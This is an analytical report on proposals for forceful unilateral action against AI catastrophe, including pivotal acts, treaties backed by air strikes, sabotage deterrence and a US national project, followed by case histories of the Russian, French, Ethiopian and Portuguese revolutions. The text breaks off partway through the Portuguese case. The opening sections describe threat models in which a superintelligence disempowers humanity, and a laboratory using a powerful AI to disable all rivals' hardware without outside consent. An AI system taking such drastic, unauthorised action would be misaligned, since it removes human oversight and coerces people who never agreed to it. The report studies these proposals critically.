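# What revolutionary history suggests about drastic unilateral action to prevent AI catastrophe

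## What has been proposed, and what history is being asked

Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have considered stopping it by force. Their proposals range from a single laboratory disabling its rivals' hardware to air strikes on data centres and permanent worldwide control of computing. Most involve drastic unilateral action, meaning a large, forceful and hard-to-reverse step that one actor takes without the consent of those it binds. They raise the question of whether the danger, if real, justifies one actor in removing it by force. People have faced much the same question over tyranny, famine, foreign attack and overpopulation, and have often answered yes, with mixed results.

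The fear is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Engineers would train such a system with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing out its goals. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system would pursue in circumstances unlike its training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence built this way could permanently disempower humanity, perhaps to stop humans from building a competitor or merely as a side effect of pursuing something else. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

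In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer, gives two reasons for urgency. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas.) The first is that engineers can ordinarily fail and try again, but a failure with a dangerous enough system would kill the people who would have made the second attempt. The second is competition, because he estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

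Many researchers put the odds of disaster far lower than Yudkowsky does, though not at zero. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. They also cite Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%.

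### Acting from inside a laboratory

In AI safety writing, a pivotal act is a single action, usually carried out with powerful AI, that decisively lowers the chance of catastrophe. The fullest definition is in *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Under that definition, the action has to make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry calls the definition "guarded" because people will want to stretch the term to cover work they already had in mind. Its analogy is a dealer who turns over cards until an ace appears, where a black ace is a hostile superintelligence and a red ace a friendly one. Changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and slowing the deal by 1% would be much further from pivotal.

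*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to people using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A reader replied that a delay can qualify if somebody also has a plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety.

Some of the candidates in Arbital are peaceful, such as raising human intelligence far above its present maximum. The candidate at issue here is preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, which in practice means stopping everyone else who is trying to build one. Yudkowsky's usual illustration is "burn all GPUs", the processors on which developers train AI. He does not advocate this, but he maintains that some act of nearly that force is necessary. He explains in the MIRI essay that he chose the example because it slightly overestimates the power required, and that every pivotal act he knows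 of is outside the range of respectable discussion.

Yudkowsky argues that the leading laboratory must act because a less careful one will catch up if it holds back. Building only a weak, harmless system would delay this only a little. The laboratory therefore has to use the short period when few others have the capability to do something that prevents all of them from building a lethal system. Its staff cannot do this unaided, since their opponents are about as capable as they are, so it needs an AI that can do what they cannot. An AI that powerful would not be safe by virtue of being weak. Yudkowsky concludes that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning that anything weak enough to be safe would be too weak to work.

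On this account, the laboratory acts without permission from anyone outside it. There is surprisingly little detail about what would happen afterward. The Arbital entry expresses the hope that a limited AI would suppress hostile superintelligences only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage, but it does not describe who would govern in the meantime or what would oblige them to stop.

Critics within the field doubt that safety has to come from a single drastic act. One of them, in the discussion beneath the LessWrong essay, wrote that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. A defender of the concept replied that rules of thumb about complex systems don't help anyone recognize an exception, and that what happens with AGI will depend on its own causes and won't resemble unrelated past events. The critic answered that commandos storming the control room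 could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but that most of a nuclear plant's safety comes from layers of small precautions. If the defender is right about AGI, history can contribute less, so the objection deserves an answer.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) agrees that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to having one agent bring it about, partly because an institution known to be planning this would frighten its rivals into rushing. He instead proposes a pivotal process, in which many institutions acting separately reach the same result. He imagines, for example, several states and companies each installing parts of a network that physically disables computers running rogue AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run this network, what violence its operators would use on countries that refused monitoring, and whether they would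 stay friendly to their citizens. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about these things being scary.

Yudkowsky has a point, since people who refuse are still coerced when the work is divided among many parties. But dividing it changes how many parties must agree before the coercion starts and how many can stop it afterwards.

### A treaty with air strikes behind it

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 essay for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) urged governments to impose an indefinite worldwide halt on large training runs, with no exception for armies. Governments would track every GPU sold and keep lowering a ceiling on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that advanced AI requires. If a country built a large cluster outside the agreement, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky also urged nuclear powers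 to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

Readers of extracts posted on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether this was treaty enforcement. One pointed out that the strikes would hit countries that had never signed. Another replied that a state openly flouting the Biological Weapons Convention might expect a military response whether or not it had joined. A third attributed the disagreement to different estimates of the probability of doom, arguing that a much greater risk of nuclear war may be worth running if doom is more than 99% likely, but that the plan is "absolutely insane" if the probability is under 20%. That explanation seems right, and it means that the case for such a policy depends heavily on a probability that experts cannot agree on.

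*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, April 2026) restated the proposal with firmer limits. Strikes would come only after diplomacy had failed and would use only conventional weapons, preserving the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons. The paper gives the example of North Korea running an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips. Yudkowsky argues that the great powers should tell North Korea plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the data centre if it keeps running. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but would go ahead with the strike despite that possibility.

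Earlier draft treaties did not mention bombing. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban above a computing threshold, told states to report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, and left enforcement to an agency that states would negotiate later. The text that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is far more explicit about enforcement.

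Their draft would outlaw any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), slightly less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than that of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. Ten years at that rate would cut it nearly sixty-thousandfold, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Unless the research stopped, surveillance would have to keep spreading. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that joint restraint would only postpone disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide, and the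 draft tries to bring about that halt.

Article XII, on "Protective Actions", permits the use of force. A state with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, may sabotage the work electronically, seize the chips or destroy them by military means. The action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The state must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. The other signatories promise not to retaliate.

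The weak point is authorisation, because the article lets any one member state judge the evidence and strike without prior approval. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, reviews each action for compliance. If the council reaches its findings by consensus, as it does for inspections and amendments, either country could block a finding against itself. An action ends when the coalition certifies that the threat has gone, when the target verifiably gives up or loses its chips, or when the attacking state decides that the danger is over.

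The agreement is designed to be hard to leave. A state has to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains open to attack afterwards. The drafters suggest conditions for ending the halt, including years of demonstrated success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue what its makers intend) and a consensus that its methods work. They think this could take decades. So although many states would act together, the proposal is still drastic unilateral action from the non-members' point of view.

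Scher and colleagues concede that centralising chips and monitoring researchers opens some pathways to authoritarian abuse. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but it is less help in judging whether officials would hand back their powers. For that, Scher and colleagues rely on multilateral control, narrow authority and transparency.

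### Policing, sabotage and a national project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general case for standing control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that finds it. If anyone with modest equipment could make a nuclear bomb, for example, ordinary police would be useless because they mostly arrive after the crime. Bostrom argues that the world could survive such a technology only with two capacities it now lacks: preventive policing that catches nearly every individual before the act, and global governance strong enough to stop states from defecting.

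Bostrom illustrates the policing half with a device that everyone wears, whose cameras and microphones are monitored by software and checked by human officers. He presents this as what stability might require and acknowledges that it could also serve a despot. Each government would police its own population under some world authority. The policing would have no natural end, because no one could know that every civilization-destroying technology had been found. The argument is also conditional on such a technology existing, and it concerns technology in general, with AI as one possible case.

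*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a system of deterrence by sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to cripple the project, first by covert electronic means and in the extreme by attacking data centres. Each government would decide for itself whether to act, so the system needs no world authority. Ideally, the threat alone would keep every state's AI development slow, and no state would have to carry out any sabotage.

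*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI report (Barnett and Scher, 2025), considers whether that restraint could last. Rivals must be able to see and reach one another's projects, so security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology but weak enough to let a foreign intelligence service in. Today's enormous training clusters may be both visible and reachable. A method that needed fewer chips might be neither, and then the restraint would disappear without anyone choosing to end it.

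In the remaining state proposal, which Barnett and Scher call a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI first and then uses its lead to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They base the scenario on writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and by Amodei. To succeed, the project would have to stay ahead, avoid a war, keep control of its own systems, turn a technical lead into a decisive advantage, and avoid a power grab at home. One national government, perhaps one president, would authorise it. Barnett and Scher see a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI, and of bad lock-in, in which a state of affairs such as a dictatorship becomes nearly impossible to change.

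The people who made these ratings favour another plan, an international halt, so their ratings may be biased. To their credit, they give the halt only a middling score on lock-in.

### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky's essay of April 2026 is mostly about how the force behind law differs from banditry. He grants that all law ultimately rests on force, but argues that people in a well-run country can learn what the state will punish. They know, for example, that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. The force comes from a short list of known sources and is meant to be predictable and avoidable. Even an unjust law can differ from banditry in this way. Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence to work like this, with the same rule everywhere, announced so clearly that force is hardly ever used against anyone.

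Unlawful violence fails Yudkowsky's test, and he argues that it also wouldn't prevent anything. If one executive had a change of heart and tried to close a laboratory, the owners would appoint another. If one company collapsed, its competitors would buy its chips. No single researcher is indispensable. In some causes a small success brings a small benefit, as when campaigners prevent one coal plant and the planet warms slightly less. But on his premises, shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly. He also argues that violence loses the movement public sympathy, and he appeals to statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, particularly in states with functioning police.

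The essay followed an attack in the early hours of 10 April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man who had written about "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged him with crimes including attempted murder and attempted arson. On 8 July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details about the man's mental health emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures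 blamed AI's critics for inspiring political violence. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and wrote that the leaders of his movement were all begging their followers not to be violent.

The argument from futility is strong against an attack on one person or one building. It does not apply to a pivotal act, which is by definition large enough to work, so only the argument from lawfulness remains. By the 2026 standard, a laboratory that burned the world's GPUs without warning would be committing exactly the unpredictable violence that Yudkowsky deplores, however good its reasons. He now writes that only force exercised through law solves the problem, which differs somewhat from the position in the 2022 essay.

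Several readers disputed the history. One argued that Parliament's force against Charles I in the English Civil War drew its legitimacy from norms that the king was breaking, so acting against the state can be lawful. Another pointed out that the American revolutionaries won a country and the Bolsheviks put themselves in power, and that winners also write the histories and may play down their own violence. The same reader suggested a better argument against uprisings, which is that they hand power to whoever is best at violence, and that person may want something quite different from what the founders wanted. Historians can check these claims against what happened in particular places.

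### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

| Proposal | Who acts | Who authorises it | What force | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | One laboratory with a powerful AI | Nobody outside the laboratory | Disabling all rivals' hardware, or something comparable | Unspecified; at best the suppression is temporary |
| Treaty with strikes | Member states, led by the US and China | The treaty in advance; a council reviews each action afterwards | Sanctions, sabotage, seizure, conventional strikes | A strike ends when the threat does; the halt, perhaps after decades |
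| Preventive policing and global governance | Every state, under a world authority | The world authority | Constant surveillance and early arrest | No natural end |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Any rival power | Each government for itself | Covert sabotage, in the extreme strikes | When the threat stops being credible, or an agreement replaces it |
| US national project | The American government | The American government | Whatever a decisive AI lead makes possible | American control of AI development, with no agreed successor |
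| Private violence | Individuals or small groups | Nobody | Attacks on people and property | Arrest; the industry carries on |

Support for these proposals is very uneven. Critch wrote in 2022 that no successful laboratory was aiming for a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky, who did most to spread the idea, now focuses on legal measures. MIRI turned towards policy and public communication from mid-2023. Its governance researchers and Yudkowsky are the main defenders of a treaty with military enforcement, and they admit that the political will for one does not exist. Bostrom's argument is a hypothesis, and the MIRI draft comes closest to applying it to AI. Deterrence by sabotage is still associated with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, and Barnett and Scher described it in May 2025 as barely thought through. No prominent figure in the movement against superintelligence defends private violence.

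The national project has the most powerful supporters, at least for its first half, which is winning the race. A US congressional commission recommended a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project in 2024, and in September 2026 President Donald Trump proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins. His remark does not commit him to the second half, controlling everyone else's AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both statements and argues against them, because a race could be lost, could set off a war, and could end with nobody in control of the winning system. It also finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

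Others have proposed negotiated alternatives. Rendall and colleagues want the US government to work on AI safety both alone and with other governments, and to avoid provoking a race. Miotti's draft treaty would give states an international hotline for AI emergencies and an annual review conference. Barnett and Scher would have governments build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development together, before anyone has agreed to use it. Even the MIRI treaty has a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building between states. All of these begin with consent, so the hard case for each is a developer who refuses, which is the case the forceful proposals are meant to address.

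### The historical comparison

The pivotal act and the national project both give a small group decisive power over everyone else, on the promise that it will use the power to end a danger. Their closest historical parallels are revolutions, coups and emergency rule. The obvious comparison for strikes under a treaty and sabotage between rivals is attacks on other countries' weapons programmes, which the MIRI drafters cite as precedent. Preventive policing is harder to match with one precedent, because it resembles both emergency powers that outlive the emergency and the coercive programmes that governments have built on scientific forecasts of disaster. Private violence corresponds to the armed campaigns that political scientists have compared with unarmed ones.

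None of these matches is close, and the defender of pivotal acts who called AGI a novelty was right about the technology. No past revolutionary commanded a superhuman AI, which might let a handful of people seize a state without an army's consent. But the people in these proposals would be acting in fear, often in secret, on a forecast that others dispute, and afterwards somebody would have to decide whether to give up power. There is a good deal of historical evidence about how people behave in that position.

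In this report, a revolution turned out badly if it produced a worse regime. A regime is the set of rules and people that decide who governs and how. It is worse if it kills or represses more people than its predecessor or the likely alternative, or is harder to remove. Deaths include executions, massacres, and deaths from wars and famines that the rulers' own choices brought on. Most arguments about counting begin with the war and famine deaths. Repression covers imprisonment, forced labour and the loss of political rights. How long a regime lasts matters separately, because a brutal government that falls in three years may do less harm than a milder one that nobody can remove for seventy.

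The likely alternative is the hardest of these to judge. A revolution that kills thousands may still have improved on the government it overthrew, if that government would have gone on killing. Reforms might also have come without the revolution. Comparing only before and after would miss both possibilities. Historians have to estimate the alternative case by case, from what neighbouring countries did or what the old rulers were already planning, and they will sometimes disagree.

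The difficulty is extreme with AI. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the expected loss is about 800 million lives, more than any government has ever killed. On deaths alone, nearly any regime that reliably removed the danger would be acceptable, so the argument depends on whether the regime would reliably remove it. Historical evidence can't test the 10% estimate, but it can show how often people who were sure of a danger had judged it correctly, how often the forceful remedy removed it, who held power afterwards, and whether anyone could take it from them. A failure condition is a feature of the situation or the actor that was associated with worse regimes in that evidence. The feature may not have caused the worse outcome, since countries that resort to desperate measures tend to be in serious trouble already.

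## Case histories: revolutions made against real harms

Historians compare what followed in countries that happened to differ in some important respect, because they cannot rerun a revolution with one thing changed. *The Uses of Comparative History in Macrosocial Inquiry* (Skocpol and Somers, 1980) describes two ways to do this, both dating back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In the method of agreement, a researcher takes countries that had the same outcome but were otherwise unalike, and looks for anything else they had in common. In the method of difference, the researcher compares a country where the outcome occurred with a similar country where it did not, and looks for what separated them. Skocpol and Somers consider the method of difference more powerful on its own, though a study can sometimes use both.

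The main mistake to avoid is studying only disasters. Revolutions that ended in mass killing tended to begin with a discredited government and a disloyal army, but revolutions that ended well often began the same way, so these conditions are nearly useless for predicting which revolutions will end badly.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly this can mislead. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that all of them repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes scored labour repression across the developing world, including in slow-growing countries. Repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries alone, but for 7% in the wider sample, where growth was if anything slightly slower under heavier repression.

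Research on revolutions is open to the same error. Beck (2017), in *The Comparative Method in Practice*, examined 148 comparative studies of revolution and found that only 65 explained how they had chosen their cases. A dozen revolutions, including those in Russia and France but not those in Ethiopia, Portugal or Poland, made up 39% of the cases studied. Beissinger (2023), in *The Evolving Study of Revolution*, adds that scholars have written far more about why revolutions happen than about what they lead to, and doubts that any universal theory of their outcomes can work.

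In all five countries, people were acting against a serious and real harm. The revolutions in Russia, France and Ethiopia were followed by mass killing, while Portugal and Poland became democracies. These cases can rule out some explanations, but they can't show how often revolutions fail, because there are only five and they were picked partly for their outcomes.

### Russia, 1917 to 1922

In March 1917 bread riots and a mutiny in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, brought down the tsar. A Provisional Government of liberals and, later, moderate socialists took over until voters could elect a Constituent Assembly to write a constitution. It kept Russia in the First World War, which was going badly, and it had to take account of the soviets, councils that workers, soldiers and peasants had elected. By September the Bolsheviks, a radical Marxist party under Vladimir Lenin, were winning votes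 in the soviets of Petrograd and Moscow.

That month Lenin (1917), in *The Impending Catastrophe and How to Combat It*, predicted that the railways would stop, that coal and grain would then stop reaching the factories and cities, and that famine would follow. He wrote that every party admitted this and none was acting. He called the remedies "clear, simple, perfectly feasible" and wanted the state to nationalise the banks and industrial cartels, open the books of private firms, and supervise production and distribution. In his view, only the profits of landowners and capitalists stood in the way. He insisted that there was "no middle course" between advancing towards socialism and sinking into reaction. His model was France in 1792 and 1793, which he thought had saved itself by sweeping away the old order with the ruthlessness of the Jacobins, the radical party of the French Revolution.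 He also promised the fullest democracy.

Lenin was right about the danger of hunger, but the remedy was not simple. According to Sumpf's *Russian Civil War* (2014), the tsar's government had begun requisitioning grain in 1916 to feed the cities, and the Provisional Government had extended the practice. Lenin also believed that the country had enough grain. This mattered later because it implied that if people were hungry, somebody must be hiding grain.

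Lenin had a second reason for haste, which is harder to defend. When he urged his colleagues to act, he warned that the Provisional Government might stabilise itself through the Constituent Assembly, according to 1914-1918-Online's *International Responses to the Russian Civil War (Russian Empire)*. So he wanted to act partly to stop an election from giving somebody else legitimacy.

The Bolsheviks took Petrograd on the night of 7 November 1917 (by the modern calendar) and Moscow after several days of street fighting. They had some reason to fear a counterrevolution, because General Lavr Kornilov had tried to seize Petrograd two months earlier and railway workers and soldiers had stopped him. With the Provisional Government gone, the Bolsheviks no longer had to share power with the other large socialist parties, although a breakaway faction of one of these parties joined them for a few months.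 They also banned several large opposition newspapers.

Officials and professionals then refused to work for the new government, which crippled the railways, the post and much of the administration. In December the government set up the Cheka, a political police force to fight counterrevolution and sabotage. The Cheka acquired its own troops, tribunals and prisons, so it could accuse people, try them and carry out the sentences itself. Many senior Bolsheviks strongly opposed this "state within the state", as Sumpf calls it, and some of its prisoners were comrades they had met in the tsar's jails.

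The elections to the Constituent Assembly had gone ahead in November, and 41 million people voted. The Socialist-Revolutionaries, supported mainly by peasants, won 370 of the 707 seats and the Bolsheviks won 175. The Assembly met on 18 January 1918, chose a Socialist-Revolutionary as its chairman and annulled the decrees the Bolsheviks had issued since taking power. Red Guards prevented it from meeting again, and the authorities violently broke up unarmed demonstrations in its support. The Bolsheviks had less of an emergency to justify closing the Assembly than they had for any earlier or later step. It threatened their hold on office but did not threaten Russia with famine or invasion. After it was closed, no national body could dismiss them.

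Leon Trotsky, who later built the Red Army, defended closing the Assembly by arguing that it was out of date. The Socialist-Revolutionaries had drawn up their candidate lists before their left wing grew strong, and many peasants had voted without knowing what had happened in Petrograd. Luxemburg (1922), in *The Russian Revolution*, found this a quite convincing argument for new elections. Trotsky had instead concluded that elected assemblies in general are too slow for a revolution.

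In March 1918 the Bolsheviks made peace with Germany at Brest-Litovsk because they had no army able to continue the war. Russia lost 26% of its pre-war population and about a third of its farm output under the treaty, which also helped create an armed opposition at home. The Whites, a loose alliance of officers, monarchists and conservatives, fought the Bolshevik Reds on several fronts. British, French, American and Japanese troops landed to support the Whites or to protect their own countries' interests. By October 1919 a White army was threatening Moscow.

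This emergency was real, and the Bolsheviks met it with mass conscription and terror. They held deserters' families hostage. After an attempt on Lenin's life on 30 August 1918, the Cheka began the Red Terror, a campaign of arrests and executions that the government openly proclaimed. The soviets, in whose name the party ruled, also stopped being a check on its power. When other socialists won elections to a number of provincial soviets in the spring of 1918, the Bolsheviks dissolved or overruled those soviets. By 1919 the party was placing its own candidates in the key positions.

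The cities still needed bread, so in May 1918 the government sent an armed Food Supply Army into the villages to take grain, with help from committees of poor peasants. It collected about 10% of its target. In January 1919 the government made requisition more systematic, but this worked little better. The government paid in money that was losing its value, so peasants had little reason to sow more than they could eat. Historians estimate that two to three million people joined the peasant revolts. In the province of Tambov, the Red Army eventually used 130,000 soldiers against about 30,000 rebels.

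Naumenko reports in *Stalin's Famine* that civil war destruction and requisition cut the area under cultivation by more than 30%. In 1921 a severe drought struck the Volga region, and between three and five million people died in the famine that followed. A severe drought centred on the same region had caused the famine of 1892, under the tsar, which killed about half a million. The catastrophe Lenin had predicted thus happened under his own government, and requisition, which was meant to prevent it, was one of the causes.

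Lenin replaced requisition with a fixed tax in 1921, after the revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, a former Bolshevik stronghold. The sailors had demanded free elections and freedom of speech, and the Red Army took ten days to defeat them. The party congress meeting at the time banned organised factions inside the party, although the main White army had left Russia four months earlier. The ban removed the last place where anyone could lawfully organise against the leadership.

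Rotnem (2023), in *Russian Civil War of 1918–1921*, puts the war's deaths at about seven million, and some other estimates are higher. These figures can't simply be added to the famine deaths, because historians have trouble separating the two.

### Ideology or civil war

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German Marxist, wrote her criticism before much of this had happened. According to Cliff's *Rosa Luxemburg*, she wrote it in a German prison in September and October 1918, working partly from Russian newspapers that friends had smuggled in. She supported the Bolsheviks' seizure of power. She thought the only real alternative was a military dictatorship under a general like Kaledin, who led the Don Cossacks, so moderation would have destroyed the revolution.

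Luxemburg's objection to what Lenin and Trotsky did next was mainly about knowledge. She argued that they were behaving as though the party had a finished recipe for socialism and needed only the energy to carry it out, when nobody had one. A government can tear down the old order by decree, she wrote, but it can build a new one only by trying things and learning which of them fail, and it can't learn this if critics cannot publish or organise. She made her best-known statement, that freedom is always "freedom for the one who thinks differently", as part of this argument, and said it had nothing to do with a fanatical concept of justice. Without elections and a free press, she predicted, a few dozen leaders would end up running everything, and public life would decay into assassinations and the shooting of hostages.

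The history of grain requisition fits her argument closely. The policy was failing by the end of 1918, but it took more than two further years and several armed revolts to change it.

Luxemburg wanted the Bolsheviks to hold free elections and keep power, but they probably could not have done both. She thought that bold revolutionary tactics would create a majority where none had existed. That was roughly true of the soviets in the autumn of 1917, but the later soviet elections suggest that it was no longer true by the following spring.

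Luxemburg thought that the war, the German occupation and the failure of German workers to revolt had forced much of the dictatorship on the Bolsheviks. She gave doctrine a smaller role and did not blame bad character. The danger, she thought, lay in making "a virtue of necessity". Historians still disagree about the causes. Richard Pipes, for example, held that Lenin's ideas led to dictatorship and terror from the start. Sumpf, by contrast, draws on Peter Holquist's idea of a "continuum of crisis" that began in 1914. On that account, the tsar's government had already deported whole populations and seized grain, the Provisional Government had made some of these controls more systematic, and the Bolsheviks took over these methods and used them far more brutally.

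The order of events helps separate the effects of the Bolsheviks' beliefs from those of the civil war. The press bans, the Cheka and the closing of the Assembly all came before the large-scale fighting of summer 1918, so that fighting can't explain them. The ban on factions came after the Whites had lost. In between, the terror and the seizure of grain grew with the war, and they seem unlikely to have reached the same scale in peacetime. But the Bolsheviks were partly responsible for the war. Lenin had called in 1914 for turning the world war into a civil war, and closing an elected assembly gave his opponents a cause to fight for. This suggests that the Bolsheviks' beliefs explain why they removed the checks on their power, and that the war explains much of what they did once those checks were gone.

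The new regime killed far more people than the tsar's government had, and it lasted seven decades. It is harder to compare the regime with what would likely have happened without it. The White armies carried out pogroms against Jews, and in November 1918 Admiral Kolchak, a White commander, overthrew an anti-Bolshevik government that included Socialist-Revolutionaries. The democratic centre therefore had armed enemies on both sides, and Luxemburg may have been right that without the Bolsheviks a general would have taken power. Even so, it is hard to imagine a military dictatorship forcing the whole peasantry onto collective farms. Naumenko puts the deaths in the Soviet famine of 1933 at six to ten million. There was no civil war that year, and the harvest had been almost twice as large as in 1921. She attributes the famine to collectivisation and to the state's seizure of grain, which by then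 nobody in the country could stop.

### France, 1792 to 1794

The French precedent that Lenin admired had also begun with a real danger. In April 1792 France, then a constitutional monarchy, declared war on Austria. Many deputies wanted war because they expected it to expose traitors at home. Robespierre, a leading Jacobin, warned against it. By September a Prussian army was advancing on Paris, crowds had killed more than a thousand prisoners they suspected of treason, and a newly elected assembly, the Convention, had abolished the monarchy. In the spring of 1793 Britain and Spain joined the war against France, and a large rebellion against conscription broke out in the Vendée, in the west.

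The Convention responded by creating a Revolutionary Tribunal and a Committee of Public Safety, a small executive whose mandate the Convention had to renew every month. Monthly renewal could have been a sensible safeguard, but in June armed Parisians surrounded the Convention and forced it to expel the Girondins, the Jacobins' main rivals, and after that few deputies dared to oppose the Committee. The Convention put a new democratic constitution to a popular vote, then suspended it until the war ended. The Law of Suspects allowed local committees to arrest people on vague grounds.

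The army had recovered by the end of 1793, but the Terror did not stop. In June 1794 a new law denied counsel to defendants before the Tribunal and limited the jury to acquittal or death. The Tribunal sent more people to the guillotine in the next seven weeks than in the previous fourteen months. France won a decisive battle at Fleurus during those weeks, so it is difficult to see that summer's executions as a response to invasion.

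Courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death during the Terror. Including executions without trial and deaths in prison, the usual estimate is 35,000 to 40,000 deaths. Estimates for the war in the Vendée range from somewhat over 100,000 to about 250,000 deaths, and historians disagree about how much of that killing to count as part of the Terror.

On 27 July 1794 the Convention ordered Robespierre's arrest, and he died on the guillotine the next day. The deputies acted mostly out of fear for their own lives, and some were themselves responsible for many deaths. But they could still meet, and the Committee still answered to them by law. Nobody in Russia had that power over Lenin. The Convention ended the Terror after little more than a year, but it didn't restore democracy, and five years later Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in a coup.

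Luxemburg also defended the Jacobins, arguing that the alternative in 1793 was the return of the old monarchy. Her argument is plausible for that year, but it does not justify the law of June 1794.

### Ethiopia, 1973 to 1991

In 1973 famine in Ethiopia's northern province of Wollo killed somewhere between 40,000 and 200,000 people while Emperor Haile Selassie's government tried to conceal it. A British television film exposed the famine that October. Early in 1974 soldiers mutinied over pay and conditions, and teachers, taxi drivers and trade unions went on strike. A committee of about 120 junior officers and enlisted men, known as the Derg, gradually took control. The evening before it deposed the emperor in September, the Derg had the famine film broadcast with scenes of palace luxury cut in.

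The Derg had no mass party behind it and did not promise elections by a fixed date. It suspended the constitution, dissolved parliament and banned strikes. In November 1974 it shot about 60 people without trial, most of them officials and officers of the old regime. Its radical land reform of 1975 was popular with many peasants and did abolish landlordism, one of the harms that had provoked the revolution.

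Students and left-wing parties demanded a civilian government. One of these parties, the Ethiopian People's Revolutionary Party, began assassinating officials and supporters of the Derg in 1976. Mengistu Haile Mariam, an officer who had his main rivals in the Derg killed in February 1977, responded with a campaign he named the Red Terror, after Lenin's. Militias killed suspected opponents, many of them students and schoolchildren, and left bodies in the streets as a warning. Estimates of the dead range from about 30,000 to 500,000, and the lower figures are better documented. Like Lenin, Mengistu had real enemies. Separatists controlled most of Eritrea, and by the time Somalia invaded in July 1977, he had eliminated everyone who could have restrained him.

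A second famine, from 1983 to 1985, killed between about 400,000 and one million people. Drought was one cause, but the government had also forced peasants to sell grain at low fixed prices, restricted private trade, and bombed markets and burned crops in rebel areas. It spent lavishly on the revolution's tenth anniversary while people were starving. It then moved about 600,000 northerners to the south-west, many at gunpoint, and at least 50,000 of them died.

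The emperor had fallen partly because he concealed a famine. Mengistu presided over a worse one and stayed in power for six more years, until rebel armies closed in on the capital in 1991. The imperial government had also been repressive and might well have fought the same separatists. Even if half of the later deaths would have occurred under the emperor, the revolution still produced a worse regime.

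### Portugal, 1974 to 1976

Portugal is a useful comparison with Ethiopia under the method of difference, because the two revolutions began within five months of each other and looked fairly similar. Portugal had been a dictatorship since 1926, and since 1961 it had been fighting to keep its African colonies in wars its own officers thought it could not win. On 25 April 1974 a group of mostly junior officers, the Armed Forces Movement, overthrew the government in a day. The political police killed four people when they fired into a crowd.

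As in Ethiopia, many of the officers moved sharply to the left. In March 1975, after a failed coup by conservative soldiers, the new rulers nationalised the banks and insurance companies. Farm workers occupied large estates, and civil war seemed possible that summer.

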